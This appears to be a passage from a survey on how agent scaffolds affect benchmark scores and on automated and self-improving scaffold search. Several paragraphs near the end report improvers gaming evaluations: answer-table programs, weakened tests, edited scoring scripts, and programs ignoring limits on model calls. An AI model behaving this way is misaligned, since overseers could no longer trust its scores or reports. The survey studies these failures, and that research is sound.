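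Of the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, 14 had scores that varied by at least 10 points between scaffolds. But anyone could submit results, and teams chose their own prompts and budgets. Teams that build a scaffold for this benchmark also tend to pair it with a leading model, which can widen the range of scores for strong models.

*MemoHarness* (2026) avoids part of this problem by giving several models the same modified scaffold. It used GPT-5.3-Codex to search for improvements, then tested the result unchanged on that model and six others. All seven improved on Terminal-Bench, by an average of 9.8 points.

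| Model | Original scaffold | Modified scaffold | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 5.3 |
| GLM-5 | 50.0% | 73.3% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.4% | 52.8% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 |

Across all seven models, the correlation between starting score and gain is only about −0.16. The paper suggests that GPT-4.1 gained least because a stronger starting point leaves less room to improve, but GLM-5 started from the same score and gained the most. Most of the scores are consistent with a test of 36 tasks, so a gain of 8 points may be just three more tasks solved.

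### A controlled test on GAIA

Starace tested directly whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds, and registered his predictions before collecting the data. He used GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models attempted 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each in three scaffolds:

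- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and action.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater:** one copy of the model plans, a second acts, and a third decides whether the answer is good enough.
- **Planner-then-Executor:** the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table leaves out 314 attempts by Claude models that ended because of an error involving Anthropic's web tool, all in the two planning scaffolds. The gap is the difference in points between a model's best and worst scaffold.

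| Model | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-Actor-Rater, Level 2 | Planner-then-Executor, Level 2 | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 | 4 |

Starace predicted that stronger models would have smaller gaps. The three Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from weakest to strongest. The pattern did not hold on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap. Starace concludes that better models won't necessarily reduce the effect of the scaffold.

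Every model's gap was at least slightly larger on the harder questions. With ReAct, Opus reached 83% at Level 1 but only 56% at Level 2, so a better scaffold had far more failures to fix. The planning scaffolds also handled tool errors better. When a tool returned an error at Level 2, agents reached the right answer in 57% of attempts with Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% with Planner-then-Executor, compared with 38% with ReAct.

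The Opus result is hard to attribute to the scaffold's design alone, because ReAct had a web browser while the two planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. The planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of how each one organises the work. At Level 2, they differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the pattern Starace had predicted. Much of the 28-point gap for Opus may therefore come from the difference in tools. The pattern doesn't hold for every strong model, since the two planning scaffolds were 11 points apart with Gemini.

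If the missing attempts count as failures, Opus's Level 2 gap falls from 28 points to 14. To limit costs, Starace ran every model without built-in reasoning. With reasoning turned on, a separate planning stage might have added less, because the models might have planned well enough on their own.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize runs the benchmark and published both results on the same day in September 2026.

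The Standard harness gives models from every company the same minimal interface. A model can carry notes forward but has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations the way Codex does, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort. The last column is the difference in points.

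| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two published scores come from different effort settings, maximum in one harness and high in the other, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 36 points at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

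OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens.

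Sol gained 25 points and the stronger Astra about 36, which fits the view that better models can gain more on long tasks. However, the gains aren't strictly comparable, because Sol was scored on the public games and Astra on a semi-private set. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and they have learned to rely on it. The Standard harness removes that reasoning, so part of the gain comes from restoring normal conditions. If later models learn to write good enough notes, the gain could disappear.

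ARC Prize concluded that the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with its developer's own features. It will report both, clearly labelled. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, and it thinks a future system of this kind should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. It does not claim that Astra is such a system.

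Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress between models. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

### The "30% model" and the "100% harness"

*The Model Scored 30%. The Harness Scored 100%* (Four Signals, August 2026) attributed a 70-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 entirely to the code around Claude Opus 5. Four Signals, a news aggregator, was summarising a post on the programming site dev.to. The claim goes back to an NVIDIA announcement about its agent AVO, which keeps a lasting memory and has a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. In the announcement's subheading, NVIDIA presents AVO as raising Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%.

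NVIDIA warns against using the two numbers to measure AVO's contribution. The 100% is for the 25 public games, which developers can study while they build an agent. The 30% comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reports a verified score of 30.16% at the High reasoning setting, the only one its short testing window allowed. NVIDIA used a different setting. The choice of games alone can also change a score substantially. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in ARC Prize's official result, both with the official harness.

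Another agent, VISTA, also completed all 183 levels of the public games with Opus 5, although AVO used about 12% fewer actions. Opus 5 can clearly do far more on these games with a good scaffold than its official score suggests, but measuring how much more would require running the official and scaffolded set-ups on the same games with the same reasoning setting.

### Training a model for one scaffold

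Fine-tuning can make a model both better at its tasks and more dependent on a particular scaffold. It changes the weights, so the fine-tuned models' improvements over the original models below don't come from scaffolds alone.

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) used SWE-bench Verified to test four fine-tuned coding models and the two models they came from. Each fine-tuned model appears below its original.

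| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-32B (original)** | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B (original)** | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite occurred when Nebius, which was trained on records of work in OpenHands, was moved to mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego, which was also trained on OpenHands records, did worse in OpenCode than the model it was built from because OpenCode couldn't parse most of its tool calls. Nex-N1 was trained on records in several formats, but its scores still varied by 35 points.

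Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these drops to fine-tuning because the original models varied less, by 21 and 14 points. But a model that starts at 29% can't lose many points. When moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, the original Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its successes, a larger share than any model fine-tuned from it lost. Every fine-tuned model also beat its original in every scaffold, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, so most of what they learned was useful outside the scaffold they trained in.

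Other experiments found similar drops. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in the scaffold used for training and 19.0% to 28.0% in a different one. The paper attributes the drop to habits the models learned in training, such as how they format tool calls, and recommends training with several scaffolds.

A mismatched scaffold can make useful training look harmful. *CoTrace* (2026) tested a model on SWE-bench Lite before and after fine-tuning. In mini-SWE-agent, its score fell from 34.7% to 24.7%. In a scaffold that its developers had improved alongside the model, the fine-tuned version scored 35.0%, and the number of attempts that ended without a repair fell from 155 to 64. The lower score in mini-SWE-agent came largely from the mismatch between the model and the scaffold.

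*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) gives some evidence about which parts of a scaffold become unnecessary after training. Its method trains a small coding model while other models revise the scaffold. These models write advice on repair strategies for particular tasks and change the tools and the code that runs automatically at set points. The gains from the advice remained after the researchers removed it, so the model had apparently learned the strategies. Removing the tools and automatic code lowered performance by up to 7.7 points, so training had not replaced them.

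## Can a model write a better scaffold for itself?

People usually improve a scaffold by reading the records of failed runs, guessing at the cause, changing a prompt or some code, and testing again. A language model that can program can do this work too, either on another model's scaffold or on its own. In the systems below, the scaffold changes from round to round. The weights stay fixed, and so does the improver's procedure, which people wrote: how it collects evidence, proposes changes and decides which ones to keep. (Some newer systems also rewrite the improver, which raises a separate question about whether gains compound.)

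Prompt optimisers such as GEPA run a similar loop but can change only text. A search over whole scaffolds can also change the tools, memory, control loop and the checks the system runs before it stops.

### From ADAS to Meta-Harness

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), or ADAS, has a language model write new agents as short programs. The model works from an archive of earlier agents:

1. The model reads the archive and describes an idea for a new agent.
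2. It writes the agent as a single function, then reviews the design twice to make sure it is new.
3. The system runs the agent on validation tasks. If the code produces errors, the model revises it, up to five times.
4. The agent joins the archive, and the next round begins.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) lists other systems that follow the same cycle of sampling, evaluating and repeating.

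Later work gave the improver much more evidence. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) estimates that earlier optimisers used 100 to 30,000 tokens of feedback per step, while a single test of a scaffold can produce up to 10 million tokens of records. That is far too much for a context window, so *Meta-Harness* saves the code, scores and full records of every earlier scaffold as files. The improver is a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, which searches these files with ordinary commands. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds.

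Giving the improver full records of the runs made a large difference. On a text classification task, an improver that saw only code and scores produced scaffolds with a median accuracy of 34.6% and a best of 41.3%. Adding written summaries of the runs didn't help (34.9% and 38.7%). With the full records, the median rose to 50.0% and the best to 56.7%. A score shows that a scaffold failed, but to find the cause, the improver often has to look at what the model saw many steps earlier.

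The classification search started from scaffolds that people had designed, including the one from *Agentic Context Engineering*. On test sets withheld from the improver, the chosen scaffold averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the *Agentic Context Engineering* scaffold, and added less than a quarter as much text to the context window. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% on predicting criminal charges and from 77.8% to 86.8% on diagnosing diseases, but fell from 16% to 14% on a chemistry task.

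The model inside this scaffold was GPT-OSS-120B, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 wrote the scaffold's code. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge that Opus 4.6 put into the scaffold. Testing whether a model can improve its own scaffold requires using the same model for both jobs.

### Self-Harness, step by step

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, tested this with three models: MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5. Each started with a short prompt, basic file tools and a command line. The researchers divided the tasks into a held-in set, whose records the model could learn from, and a held-out set, whose records it never saw. Each round then went as follows:

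1. **Run the tasks.** The model attempts every task twice with the current scaffold.
2. **Group the failures.** The system labels each held-in failure with what the grader rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed and what general habit lay behind it. Failures with identical labels form a group. Two runs that both timed out belong in different groups if one kept repeating a broken command and the other spent its time on a huge download.
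3. **Propose edits.** The same model, running in its current scaffold, receives the groups, a list of the parts it may change, behaviour worth preserving and a summary of earlier edits. It writes several different edits, each limited to one cause of failure.
4. **Test each edit.** The system runs each edited scaffold on both sets of tasks.
5. **Accept or reject.** A fixed rule decides which edits to keep.
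6. **Merge.** The accepted edits together form the next scaffold. If no edit passes, the old scaffold stays.

The rule compares how many attempts succeed before and after an edit. If Δ_in is the change on the held-in tasks and Δ_ho the change on the held-out tasks, the system accepts an edit only when:

Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0

An edit that gains ten successes on one set but loses one on the other therefore fails.

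MiniMax had three accepted edits to its scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks. One added an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Another corrected the format it used for images. The third interrupted it after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating itself, choose the smallest remaining step and test the result. In one task, MiniMax had to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. With the original scaffold, it explored the data at length and never wrote the file. With the edited scaffold, it wrote the answer and read the file back before stopping.

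The table gives the pass rates on held-out tasks before and after the search.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (21 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (33 tasks) | AppWorld (90 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Zhang and colleagues used 64 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the published pass rates imply that 43 were held-in and 21 were held-out. The held-in sets for the other two benchmarks had 67 and 90 tasks.

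### Why the held-out scores are not a clean test

Because the rule rejects any edit that lowers the score on the held-out tasks, those tasks are not an independent test of the final scaffolds. No final scaffold scored lower on them, but this would be likely even if many of the edits were useless.

If an edit has no effect, each of the two scores still has a slightly better than even chance of staying the same or rising, so the rule will accept a little over a quarter of such edits. The accepted edits will tend to be those that happened to do well on the held-out tasks. When a model proposes several edits per round, some of these will end up in the scaffold, and their chance gains will make it look better than it is.

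The Terminal-Bench numbers are small enough for this to matter. MiniMax tried each of the 21 held-out tasks twice, and passed 17 of the 42 attempts before the search and 26 after it. That is a gain of 21 percentage points, compared with 7 on the held-in tasks. The edits were designed to fix the held-in failures, so one would expect the larger gain there, and luck probably accounts for part of the difference. Over all 64 tasks, MiniMax gained about 12 points. GLM-5's improvement on SWE-bench Verified was one extra success in 66 attempts.

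Luck can't explain the largest gains. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps for payments, music and other services, GLM-5 went from 74 to 140 successes in 180 held-out attempts. Two instructions seem to be responsible. One was to read every page of results before changing anything. The other was to distinguish requests for information from requests for action, and to leave the answer empty when the request was for action. In one payment task, the original agent read only the first page of transactions and added a text answer that the task didn't call for. Reading every page is useful almost anywhere, but the rule about empty answers mostly teaches the model how AppWorld grades answers.

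The results show that a fixed model can find and fix faults in a very simple scaffold without help from a stronger model. A cleaner test would use a third set of tasks that never affects which edits are kept.

### What improvers change

In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) studied what coding agents do when asked to improve another agent. In 105 runs, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2-Codex worked on simple scaffolds for GPT-4.1 mini. Agents could test the modified scaffold eight times per run. VeRO saved every version, recorded every run and blocked access to the test questions.

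The best-performing set-up raised the average score across five benchmarks from 50% to 61%. Nearly all the gain came from tasks that need tools. The score rose from 7% to 26% on GAIA, the set of assistant tasks, and from 38% to 55% on a simulation of customer service for a shop. Scores on maths problems and difficult science questions hardly changed, and they stayed flat when the researchers varied the number of tests from 2 to 32.

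The improvers tried a narrow range of changes, and the range shrank as a run went on. After the first phase of a run, more than half of their attempts included a change to the prompt, and they often returned to prompt edits when a more ambitious change failed. On tool-use tasks, Ursekar and colleagues found that the best version usually appeared before the halfway point.

Prompt edits were also less effective. An improver that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings averaged 54%, as did GEPA, which worked on the same parts. The improver that averaged 61% could also change the code, although it had some human help in the form of a library of agent designs.

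In *HGM-Dual*, Paul, Quan and colleagues (2026) found similar waste in a different search, where an evolutionary method called HGM was used to improve a shopping agent. Of HGM's edits, 41.8% repeated a kind of edit it had already made, and 19.4% targeted a type of error the agent had never made. The researchers gave the editor a summary of earlier edits and their effects, and directed it to the most common errors. With these changes and the same budget of 4,000 trial plans, 64% of travel plans had no errors, compared with 30% for plain HGM and 25% for the starting agent.

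Improvements found with one model did not reliably carry over to another. Ursekar and colleagues took the best scaffolds that Sonnet 4.5 had produced for GPT-4.1 mini and ran them with other models. The customer service scaffold transferred well, adding 24 points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Sonnet 4.5. The GAIA scaffold added 5 to 8 points for three models but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 6. On the science questions, two models gained slightly and two lost 5 and 7 points. Each benchmark had only roughly 100 tasks, so chance could produce many of the smaller changes. The evidence for uneven transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence for harm.

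A change can also help the same model on one task and hurt it on another. In one run, the improver added a tool that verified answers in several steps. It raised the GAIA score by almost 6 points but lowered the score on simple factual questions by 18 points, because the extra steps interfered with answering them.

A model doesn't seem to need to be especially strong to propose useful edits to a scaffold. Shah and Kathrotia describe experiments that separately varied the model proposing the edits and the model using the scaffold. Above a basic level of competence, mid-sized models proposed edits about as good as those from leading models. The benefit depended more on the model using the new scaffold. Very weak models couldn't follow its instructions, and models of middling ability gained most. A model that improves its own scaffold may therefore lose little by working without a stronger model's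 help.

### How repeated testing produces apparent progress

A search that tests many scaffolds on the same tasks can seem to make progress with little improvement in design. It can keep a scaffold that scored well by luck, write details of the test tasks into the scaffold, or spend more compute on every attempt.

Luck alone can have a large effect on scores. If a rerun changes about 13% of outcomes, as it did in Liu and Han's tests, the score from a single run on 89 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. If a search tries 60 scaffolds that are all equally good, the best score will typically be about 6 points above their true average.

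Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, measured how much of the gain from a scaffold search carried over to other tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the tasks and proposed changes to the scaffold. The search used 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The researchers then tested the resulting scaffolds on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three benchmarks of office and professional work. They compared an unrestricted search with their own method, RRSI, which limits both the changes the model can propose and those the system accepts.

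RRSI has three main limits on proposals. The first is a cap on the number of separate changes in one proposal, which falls over the T rounds of the search. In round t it is about:

b_t = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

If the cap on changes per proposal starts at 5 and ends at 1, it is 3 at the halfway point. Early proposals can combine several changes to try a new design, while later ones have to be small enough to show which change made the difference. The second limit is that the improver has to take into account a record of every earlier edit and its result. Third, when progress stalls, RRSI reserves part of the cap for components the improver hasn't tried changing.

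Other limits apply after the improver has written a proposal. A separate copy of the model reads it and rejects any that contain names, values or answers from the test tasks. This happens before testing, so a proposal that leaks answers never gets a high score. RRSI also reruns the original scaffold several times to measure the normal variation in scores, δ. A new scaffold has to score at least S* − δ, where S* is the best score so far, so the search can't slide downhill through a series of small losses. If a scaffold gains more than δ, its extra token use also has to satisfy:

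ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

Here ΔC is the proportional increase in tokens, ΔS is the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ are constants. A bigger gain in score can justify a bigger increase in tokens. RRSI also marks for deletion any components that have not produced a gain for some time.

The table shows the scores with and without these restrictions.

| Search | Tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
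|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting scaffold) | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Unrestricted | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Without the limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Without the limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestricted search gained 3.4 points on the 120 tasks used in the search, 2.0 on other legal tasks and 0.6 on the other benchmarks, while using more than twice as many tokens. Most of the gain carried over to new tasks of the same type, so it did not come simply from memorising the original tasks, but most of it seems to have been specific to Harvey LAB. RRSI gained only 1.1 points on the tasks used in the search but 3.9 on the other benchmarks.

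Testing only on held-out tasks from the same benchmark would not have shown this, because every search in the table scored between 88.7 and 89.2 on those tasks. Xia and colleagues also ran Meta-Harness from the same starting scaffold. It reached 93.0 on the tasks used in the search, the highest of any method, but gained only 0.9 points on the other benchmarks. Two other methods, AHE and TTHE, scored below the starting scaffold on those benchmarks.

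RRSI's developers ran these comparisons themselves and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals. A language model also grades Harvey LAB and some of the other benchmarks, so a scaffold could gain points by writing in a style that the grader scores highly. To check this, Xia and colleagues ran RRSI on engineering design tasks graded by simulators. It gained 4.9 points on the tasks used in the search and 4.3 on a different engineering benchmark, so the gains don't depend on how a model grades writing style. Some of RRSI's improvement may still come from extra compute, because its scaffold used 55% more tokens than the original.

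Repeated testing also rewards cheating when the test software allows it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a search that produced programs that were just tables of the visible tests' answers, which passed every visible check and failed completely on hidden ones. Other audits found that improvers often weakened tests or edited scoring scripts when they had permission to change them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping the grader and its logs where the improver cannot write to them.

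### Rewriting everything or one part at a time

Shah and Kathrotia also ran their own experiment on 60 bug repairs from SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted the repairs, but a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote most of the changes to the scaffold, so this was not a test of self-improvement. The starting scaffold had 142 lines of Python and allowed 12 turns per task. Twenty tasks from SymPy, a maths library, guided the search for a better scaffold. The final test used 20 other SymPy tasks and 20 from Django, a web framework.

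| Method | Tasks solved (of 40) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 2 | 114,800 |
| Best of three attempts | 2 | 237,600 |
| Written rules added to the prompt | 1 | 60,500 |
| Rewrite of the whole scaffold, unchecked | 17 | 451,600 |
| One part at a time, with checks | 16 | 46,700 |

Code worked better than written rules at making the model test its changes. The first rule told the model never to finish without making and testing a change, but on the Django tasks, the share of runs that finished without doing so rose from 15% to 30%. The version built one part at a time used code to stop the model from finishing until it had changed something, the changed files compiled and a test had passed. With that code in place, no run on those tasks finished without a tested change.

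The two successful methods changed the scaffold in different ways. The full rewrite raised the turn limit from 12 to 28 but kept long file contents and command outputs in the history, so token use almost quadrupled. The method that changed one part at a time shortened old outputs and showed the model only part of a large file. It also proposed a higher turn limit. With that change, the model solved more development tasks but fewer validation tasks and exceeded the token limit, so the system rejected it.

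With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the checked method solved one task fewer than the full rewrite, which is effectively a tie. When Shah and Kathrotia moved both scaffolds to the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the checked version solved 15 tasks and the full rewrite solved 12, a gap that chance could easily produce. Their abstract describes the checked method as outperforming the full rewrite, but its advantage is much clearer in token use. It used about a tenth as many tokens with Flash and less than a quarter as many with Argon.

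The jump from 2 tasks to 16 reflects the weakness of the starting scaffold as much as the success of the search. SWE-agent had already solved 18% of 300 SWE-bench problems with the much weaker GPT-4 Turbo, so if a 2026 model solves only 5%, its scaffold is holding it back badly. In many runs, the model spent all 12 turns rereading large files, a problem that human designers had already dealt with by limiting how much of a file the model sees.

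### Starting from a good scaffold

Searches that begin with a good human-made scaffold usually gain less. Ursekar and colleagues tested this directly on GAIA by giving the same improver two starting agents. One had four tools and a 25-line prompt, while the other had six tools, a 140-line prompt and the ability to read PDFs and spreadsheets. The largest gains on three test sets were 10.5 to 13.3 points for the simple agent and 4.5 to 6.9 for the better one. Each figure is the best of many runs, so luck probably inflates them all, though not obviously more for the simple agent.

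The table compares searches from different starting points. *CoTrace* trains weights in other experiments, but its row comes from a run that changed only the scaffold.

| Search | Starting scaffold | Before | After | Were these tasks used in the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia, one part at a time | 142 lines of code | 5.0% | 40.0% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen on Terminal-Bench | Short prompt and basic tools | 23.8% | 38.1% | Yes, to accept edits |
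| Lee and colleagues, text classification | Several human designs (best 40.9%) | 40.9% | 48.6% | No |
| Ursekar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench | Terminus-KIRA | 30.3% | 30.3% to 37.1% | Yes |
| *CoTrace*, Qwen3.5-9B on terminal tasks | A carefully tuned scaffold | 75.5% | 79.4% | Yes, to compare versions |
| Xia and colleagues, Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus-2 | 74.2% | 80.2% | Yes |
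| The same scaffold on SWE-bench Verified | Terminus-2 | 82.0% | 83.8% | No |

Ursekar and colleagues ran three searches on Terminus-KIRA, an open-source scaffold for command-line work. The original scaffold solved 27 of 89 tasks, and the scaffolds produced by the searches solved 27, 30 and 33. If the best of these changed the outcomes of 12 tasks, about as many as might change in a rerun, it would have gained nine tasks and lost three. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

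Two of the searches found a real bug in the code that reads tool calls, which had caused 11 crashes. One search fixed it, but its scaffold solved no more tasks than the original because its other changes broke as many tasks as they repaired. The search with the best score never fixed the bug. An improver can evidently find bugs that human developers missed and still not raise the overall score.

In *CoTrace*, the improvement from 75.5% to 79.4% is four tasks out of 102, and reruns varied by about two tasks. The search gained one task with the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but another run with the 9B model gained nine. That run was also meant to train the model, but the system rejected every new set of weights, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. One search may therefore be a poor guide to what the method can find, although both 9B runs chose their changes partly by their scores on these same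 tasks.

The strongest evidence that a search can beat good human designs comes from Lee and colleagues' text classification test, because it used fresh questions and compared the search's scaffold with the best published ones. They also report that their command-line scaffold beat Terminus-KIRA with Claude Haiku 4.5. In Xia and colleagues' coding experiment, the gain was 6.0 points on the benchmark used in the search but 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified, and a gain that small usually takes repeated runs to detect.

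Well-built scaffolds for the same model usually score within a few points of each other, so a search that starts with one may find little to improve. Searches are more clearly useful when nobody has yet built a good scaffold for a new model or an unusual task. They may save labour even when they only match human work. Human developers don't improve their scaffolds steadily either, as the Qwen Code releases showed. A fair comparison would give engineers and an automatic improver the same starting scaffold and the same number of test runs, then test both results on new tasks. Ursekar and colleagues list the lack of a human baseline among their study's limitations.

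## Do the gains compound when the improver is improved too?

In the searches described so far, people wrote the improver's procedure, and it stayed the same in every round. But an improver is also a model in a scaffold, so a coding agent can rewrite that scaffold like any other program. If a better improver finds better changes, including changes to itself, each round could produce a larger gain than the one before, with no new training.

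### How to test for compounding

Let G(I, h, C) be the average gain on new tasks when improver I starts from scaffold h and spends an amount of compute C. If I₀ is the original improver and I₁ and I₂ are later versions of it, the gains compound when:

G(I₂, h, C) > G(I₁, h, C) > G(I₀, h, C)

For the gains to compound, each later improver has to gain more than the one before it from the same compute and starting scaffold. If the only evidence is that I₁ beats I₀, the advantage could come from a single repair that nobody can repeat. The compute used to produce the later improvers also counts. If a new improver saves 100 test runs per project but took 500 to produce, it reduces the total number of test runs only after five projects.

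A rising best score does not show that the gains compound, because the best score so far can never fall, and a fixed improver will usually raise it for a while just by trying more candidates.

A score can rise faster and faster even if the improver itself never changes. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the improver perfects one step per round. The chance of finishing the task starts at 0.1% and doubles every round, reaching 3% after five rounds, 50% after nine and 100% after ten. The improver does the same amount of work each round, but each repair raises the chance of success by more because fewer weak steps remain.

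Slowing progress does not rule out compounding, because even a much better improver can add little once few failures are left to fix. A fair comparison therefore needs to start the original and improved improvers from the same scaffold, give them the same budget, and test them on tasks that neither has used.

### STOP, a program that improves itself

An early version of this idea used GPT-4. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, define an improver as a program that takes a scoring function u, a current solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

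s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first improver asked the model for several candidate solutions and returned the one with the highest score. Because an improver is a program too, it can serve as the solution that needs improving. Its own score, û(I), is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks. Each round runs the current improver on its own code, and the result replaces it:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

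The main test task was to work out a hidden rule about strings of bits from examples, some of them wrongly labelled. With GPT-4, the first improver scored about 61%, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%, and some got stuck with an improver that returned every solution unchanged.

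Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers after four rounds and compared it with the original on five new tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | Original improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between string grids | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
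| Hidden rule without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

Both improvers used the same model and started from the same solutions, and the later one, I₁, did better on every task. This is good evidence that I₁ can beat I₀, but I₁ may have used more compute. One improver from a longer run kept its three best solutions and prompted the model for more candidates over several rounds, which uses more model calls than a single round.

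The experiment also shows why researchers have to enforce equal budgets from outside the programs. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the search kept them. Another program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and scored over 1,000% accuracy.

The comparison doesn't show that the later improver was also better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a program can be good at improving solutions to ordinary tasks without being good at improving its own code. They also did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those designed by experts.

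### Coding agents that edit their own code

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, applied the idea to a full coding agent. The agent can change all of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and helper agents. In each round, the system tests the newest version, then has the best version so far study the earlier results and write the next one. It chooses the best version by a combination of score, cost and time per problem:

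U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

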